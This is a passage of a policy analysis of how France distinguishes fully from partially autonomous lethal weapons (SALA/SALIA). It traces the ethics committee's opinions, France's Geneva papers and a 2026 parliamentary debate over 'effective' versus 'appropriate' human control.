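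The committee answered that the line must rest on technical and organisational safeguards as well as on proper use. It lists ways to let people take back control, including self-destruction if contact is lost, constant communication, position tracking, a device for aborting a manoeuvre, and orders confirmed by two different means. This sensibly addresses the problem in paragraph 55, because a weapon that physically cannot leave its area does not depend on its commander's restraint to stay there. But the committee offers these measures as options, and calls a shut-off device "merely one solution" among others, so no particular device marks a weapon as a SALIA.

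Pelliard names three means of control: limits on the mission, trust that the machine will respect them, and a human veto. He wants at least two in place but thinks none can be strictly guaranteed. Unlike a conventional algorithm, AI does not guarantee a result, and it depends on its training data. He gives the example of a camera system that was trained to spot threats off Toulon, among hills and yachts, and would not suit the port of Abu Dhabi. The veto needs a communication link, which may fail under water or when jammed.

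If an enemy jams the hypothetical munition's radio, only the limits and the trust remain. In that case, French doctrine requires a semi-autonomous weapon to keep to the last framework it received. On Berthier's scale, the munition would move from level 4 to level 5 in mid-flight, at least until the link came back.

Outsiders could check some of these safeguards. An inspector examining a munition could measure its endurance and check for a self-destruct charge and a radio link. A boundary written in software is much harder to verify, because the inspector would need the code, probably the training data, and some assurance that neither would change in the next update.

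States are not offering that kind of access. Before the Geneva group adopted its report, Turkey's delegate said that nothing in it should be read as requiring states to share source code or training data, according to the United Nations transcript. A treaty with inspections is not close either. *You cannot hold a machine accountable* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the November 2026 talks ended without a mandate to negotiate one. Talks will continue until 2028.

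The organisational safeguards are also hard to see from outside. The committee relies mainly on the ministry's own audit, legal and technical staff, and mentions a parliamentary office only as one body that might examine exports. It does list questions for the legal review of each weapon. These include whether the system should be able to open fire without human intervention, until what stage commanders can cancel its action, whether it goes on learning during missions, and what it should do if communication breaks down. If the ministry published its answers, members of parliament could at least compare them with the committee's guidelines without seeing the code.

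The broader test is also hard to verify, because an outsider cannot easily tell whether an operator confirmed a strike. But investigators may sometimes be able to show that a munition attacked with no link to its operator. It is harder to show that a munition could have left its search area when it never did. Engineers with full access to a French weapon can apply the committee's test, but foreign governments and the French public mostly have to trust the ministry's account of the result.

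## Whether the committee's opinion became government policy

The Defence Ethics Committee can only advise, so its distinction between fully and partially autonomous weapons would become French policy only if the government adopted it. In April 2021 the ministry condemned fully autonomous weapons, which Parly had already refused, but postponed comment on the committee's acceptance of partially autonomous ones. That acceptance contained most of what was new in the opinion, and the government endorsed it five months later in a paper for the Geneva talks.

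### The paper of 27 September 2021

In this paper, France proposed that states commit not to develop, acquire or use fully autonomous lethal weapons. States would regulate partially autonomous ones through national policies and measures, because these weapons could bring "important operational benefits" if all the guarantees of correct use were met. The rules would not apply to remotely piloted or automated weapons, and they should not "unduly hamper" progress in the technology.

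France had not previously proposed separate rules for partially autonomous weapons in Geneva. Its 2017 proposal with Germany called for a political declaration and a code of conduct, without such rules. France's definition of full autonomy was older, but it took its definition of partial autonomy from the committee, in places word for word.

The safeguards also follow the opinion closely. France asked for legal review throughout a weapon's life, risk assessment with technical and organisational safeguards, training, and an unbroken chain of responsibility and command. These match four of the committee's five guarantees. The fifth, confidence in the automated functions, appears partly under risk assessment. France wrote that its national guidance built on the opinion's recommendations and on its own earlier papers. This is the best evidence that the opinion became policy, because governments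 are accountable for what they submit to other states.

The committee had also wanted France to refuse to export SALA, but the government's proposed commitment does not mention export. The government's wording is stricter on another point. The committee's definition requires, among other things, that a SALA can change its own rules. The French paper counts a weapon as fully autonomous if it acts without any human supervision, either by setting its own objectives or by changing its mission framework without human validation. An unsupervised munition that follows a fixed instruction to search beyond its assigned area would therefore count as fully autonomous in the French paper, but it is doubtful that it would under the committee's definition.

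The paper leaves unclear whether a machine may decide to fire. France lists engagement among the functions that commanders may assign to the machine, and describes partially autonomous weapons as having "decision-making autonomy" in those functions. Later, France calls on states to ensure that humans will always "make critical decisions over the use of force", but does not define a critical decision.

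If the critical decision is to send the weapon on its mission, the two passages agree. If it is to strike a particular target, "assigning" engagement to the machine means little more than letting it carry out an attack that a person has approved. The first reading makes better sense of the phrase "decision-making autonomy". But the sentence about critical decisions favours the second, because it lists them separately from the rules of engagement and the mission framework, which people must also define. France had the chance to clarify what Macron's green light meant but did not.

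### From renunciation to prohibition

France continued to reject full autonomy and accept partial autonomy, but its rejection became firmer. In 2020, de Ganay and Gouttefarde had praised France for regarding a preventive ban as pointless. In a paper for the November 2024 meeting of CCW parties, however, France (2024) argued that states should renounce and prohibit autonomous weapons that forces could not use in accordance with humanitarian law. It identified these as "fully" autonomous weapons, which act outside any form of human subordination. It wrote that other weapons with some autonomy raised different problems and did not require a ban.

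The government wanted the ban to be agreed in Geneva, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). The English version of France's *Working Paper* (2024) called the CCW "the most appropriate forum". France also sent its views to the UN Secretary-General that year, in response to a General Assembly resolution of December 2023. In that submission, it also described itself as a driving force in the debate, especially within the CCW.

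Two joint texts followed in 2025. On 11 February, during the AI summit in Paris, 27 states signed a declaration on human control of weapons that use AI. They pledged not to use lethal weapons that operate outside all human control and a responsible chain of command, according to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 80* (2026), the minutes of a committee meeting. In September, France and 38 other parties backed Brazil's *Joint statement to the September 2025 session of the CCW GGE LAWS* (2025), as did three observer states. These 42 states, which did not include the United Kingdom, said the Geneva draft was ready for formal negotiation, according to Article 36's *UK stays mute as France, Germany and 40 more states agree*.

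France was thus willing to negotiate on a draft that defines autonomous weapons more broadly than France does. This is consistent with its policy, because a treaty could define the weapons broadly and prohibit only some of them. But under the draft's definition, international rules would cover many of the weapons that France calls partially autonomous.

### The opinion of January 2025

The committee returned to the subject on 14 January 2025, in the French Ministry of the Armed Forces' *Opinion on the use of artificial intelligence technologies*. The ministry had asked for advice on AI in defence generally, and the committee answered with nine principles and twelve guidelines. It presented the opinion as a follow-up to its 2021 opinion.

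Most of it extends the earlier advice to systems that are not weapons. Human decisions must depend on the context and the command's assessment of the situation. Chains of responsibility must be clear, and they reach back to manufacturers, programmers and the people who label training data. Soldiers must keep the skills to fight without AI.

One guideline is directly relevant to the distinction between SALA and SALIA. The committee wrote that the acceptable level of automation depends on the circumstances, so AI should "where appropriate" let commanders and their delegates adjust how automated certain functions are. In a weapon, this could mean that the crew confirms each strike near a town but turns confirmation off over the open sea.

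Aurélien Saintoul, a member of parliament for the left-wing party La France insoumise, called this a troubling shift. In July 2026 he told the National Assembly's foreign affairs committee that the ethics committee had at first excluded autonomy and now recommended flexibility. He feared it was opening the way to what arms engineers sometimes call "autonomy contracts", which he thought raised problems very close to those of SALA. He was wrong about the ethics committee's original position, because the 2021 opinion had already accepted weapons that open fire within limits, but his worry about adjustable weapons is reasonable. Jean-Louis Roumégas, a Green member, thought French doctrine was not clear enough on this case. If a crew can turn up a weapon's autonomy during a mission, its classification depends on who may do so and whether anything stops the crew from raising it too far. The guideline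 leaves this to command "and its delegates".

### What members of parliament took the policy to be

In May 2026, Socialist members of the National Assembly tabled a resolution calling for a binding treaty on autonomous weapons. The European affairs committee examined it on 17 June. The rapporteur, Pierre Pribetich, was one of the resolution's sponsors. He had heard from two lawyers from the armed forces ministry, a former French negotiator in Geneva, the French Red Cross and the scientific director of Thales, a defence company.

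Pribetich (2026), in *Rapport fait au nom de la commission des affaires européennes*, described a SALIA as a weapon that works only within a strictly defined framework and in foreseen situations, and for which a human must make the final decision to engage. He cited the 2021 opinion for the distinction, but the opinion does not require a human to make that decision. On his description, France refuses the loitering munition that chooses which radar vehicle to attack, even though the ethics committee would class that munition as a SALIA.

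He also wrote that the French position separates limited autonomy from "decision-making autonomy" over lethal force. A French paper from September 2021 had used "decision-making autonomy" for something partially autonomous weapons are allowed to have. Still, his reading had some basis in official texts, since the same paper reserves critical decisions over the use of force for humans.

Others, like Pribetich, took the policy to be stricter than the opinion. Saintoul told the June meeting that French doctrine guarantees a "human in the loop" for every weapon, which, as Pribetich explains the term, means that a person takes part directly in the decision. De Ganay and Gouttefarde, who had also questioned the ministry's officials, had understood the policy much the same way in 2020. This suggests that the ministry had not made its position on firing clear, even to people whose job was to find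 it out.

Simpler weapons were also hard to classify. During the June debate, Pribetich offered a remotely guided missile as an example of a SALIA, although both France's 2021 paper and the committee's opinion exclude remotely piloted systems.

Other observers took the policy as settled. The French business school EGE said the 2021 opinion had consolidated the national position, which rejects SALA and allows SALIA under strict conditions. French senators went further in a report on drone warfare, summarised by Theatrum Belli, writing that France already uses SALIA under human control.

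### The charge that the line is too formal

Pribetich also thought the criterion was flawed. He called the distinction between SALA and SALIA "excessively formal" and open to circumvention. He argued that once states agreed on a threshold, they would have an incentive to build weapons just below it and keep the means of crossing it quickly, which they would surely do in a war. He compared this, with reservations, to states that stay just short of a nuclear weapon.

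The ethics committee's own texts make it hard to dismiss the concern that a partially autonomous weapon (SALIA) could be converted into a fully autonomous one (SALA). Where only a safeguard separates the two, removing it may take much less work than building a new weapon. The committee's advice that crews should be able to adjust the level of automation makes the problem worse.

Pribetich preferred to judge a weapon by whether human control over it is real and identifiable, based on how much the operator knows, whether they can interrupt the weapon, how much time they have and how predictable it is. These criteria are closer to what people fear about autonomous weapons than whether software can rewrite its rules. But they also need thresholds, such as how many seconds the operator must have, and states could build weapons to meet those as well. Pribetich conceded that meaningful human control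 was not yet defined well enough.

### The resolution and the word "effective"

Constance Le Grip, a member of President Macron's party group, led the defence of the existing approach. She agreed that France should oppose weapons operating outside all human supervision and should seek a binding treaty. But she worried that the draft resolution's definition, borrowed from Geneva, was broad enough to cover semi-autonomous systems already in service or in development, such as missile defences. The committee adopted her amendment stating that the definition does not cover SALIA, "whose regulated use remains conceivable". Pribetich supported it, saying that SALIA existed and that members should not be naive.

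The amended text is difficult to apply because it keeps the Geneva definition but excludes weapons with autonomous functions under human control. The loitering munition fits the definition and may also fit the exclusion. The text also attributes the exclusion to the Geneva experts, although their definition contains no exception for SALIA.

Le Grip failed to replace "effective human control" with "appropriate human control". In her view, "effective" implied that a person must intervene directly and continuously throughout a mission. She wrote that France had defended "appropriate" control in Geneva for years. Under that standard, the degree and timing of control depend on the system, the mission and the context, and control includes checking data, testing the system and setting limits on where and when it operates. Stronger control beforehand, she argued, permits greater autonomy afterwards.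 Her account describes the ethics committee's approach more accurately than Pribetich's does, and more frankly than ministers usually had.

Pribetich replied that "appropriate" control would mean partly losing control of the weapon. For him, control is effective if people understand the system and its limits, can monitor it and detect errors, have the time and means to intervene, and can override or stop it. People can do all this without intervening continuously, so Le Grip overstated what "effective" control requires, but his test is still stricter than hers. For example, a crew that can recall a munition by radio has effective control only if it also has time to spot a mistake. Under Le Grip's "appropriate" control, the limits set before launch might be enough. Parly had instead used "sufficient" at Saclay, as did the government in its September 2021 paper.

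The committee kept the stricter wording on control while adding the SALIA category that Le Grip wanted to protect. It also asked for "a public and transparent clarification" of the French position on autonomy in lethal weapons. This request, proposed by Pribetich, replaced a paragraph in the original draft that invited the government and the European institutions to establish a doctrine. Le Grip had wanted to delete that paragraph because she thought doctrine on the use of weapons was a matter for each state, but she accepted the replacement.

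Neither side disputed that France had a doctrine or that it came from the ethics committee. Pribetich called the 2021 opinion the basis of current French doctrine on SALA, and in July he told the foreign affairs committee that the government had relied on the opinion. Le Grip wrote that the committee's two opinions formalised the doctrine, but she did not cite a decision by the minister. By contrast, the ministry had issued its 2024 AI strategy as a formal instruction to all its services. Because the doctrine's defenders trace it to advisory opinions, outsiders are left unsure which of the committee's conditions bind the armed forces.

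Le Grip proposed a line saying that regulation should cover the uses of military AI and not research, and she attributed this to the ethics committee. But the principle she cited requires only that people conduct research responsibly and with ethical reflection, and in 2021 the committee had asked for strict oversight of research into autonomy in weapons. Pribetich also wanted limits on research, but members rejected her amendment.

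### The quarrel over Geneva

Le Grip considered the CCW the only suitable forum for a treaty. She argued that a treaty binds only the states that join it, so one without the main military powers would have limited effect, and that a parallel conference would disperse diplomatic effort. Saintoul called the French position "hypocritical" and thought France was using the forum as an excuse. He said Russia was refusing all progress there, which allowed France to blame someone else. He wanted willing states to negotiate outside the CCW and to discuss openly whether giving up these weapons would put them at a military disadvantage.

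In April, Lachaud, Abomangoli and colleagues (2026), from his party, had called France's position on a treaty "still uncertain" in *Amendement n°DN435* and asked the Assembly to write active participation in UN negotiations into the military planning law. That was unfair on one point, since France had already declared the Geneva draft ready for negotiation, but it was less clear what France would do if the Geneva talks failed.

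Pribetich regarded the CCW as the right place for negotiations, but after thirteen years of talks he did not want to rely on it alone. He pointed to the treaty banning anti-personnel mines, which reduced their use even though some states kept using them. The committee mostly sided with him. Its text supports opening negotiations within the CCW and calls for a separate conference of like-minded states, though Le Grip had the passages addressed to the European institutions removed.

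On 15 July, with twelve members present and no votes against, the foreign affairs committee adopted an amended version that added references to the January 2025 opinion and the Paris declaration. None of the amendments that members debated concerned the SALIA exclusion or the request for clarification. Under the Assembly's rules, the text would become final unless someone requested a debate in the full chamber within fifteen days of its publication. Pribetich explained that even a final resolution only indicates to the government what parliament wants.

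It asked France, among other things, to promote the opening of negotiations at the CCW review conference in November 2026. Conditions seemed more favourable than before, because the expert group had agreed on elements of an instrument in September. But the chair of the preparatory committee said, according to a United Nations transcript, that the group had done so "without prejudging its nature", which left open whether the instrument would be binding. Stanciuc reported that Russia blocked formal negotiations at the conference.

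Saintoul was right that Russia would prevent progress in Geneva. France may still have sincerely preferred a forum that includes Russia, but the lack of progress there weakens the case for waiting. The next two years of talks may produce no binding definition, so for now only the French government can give an authoritative answer on whether a French weapon may choose its own target and fire.
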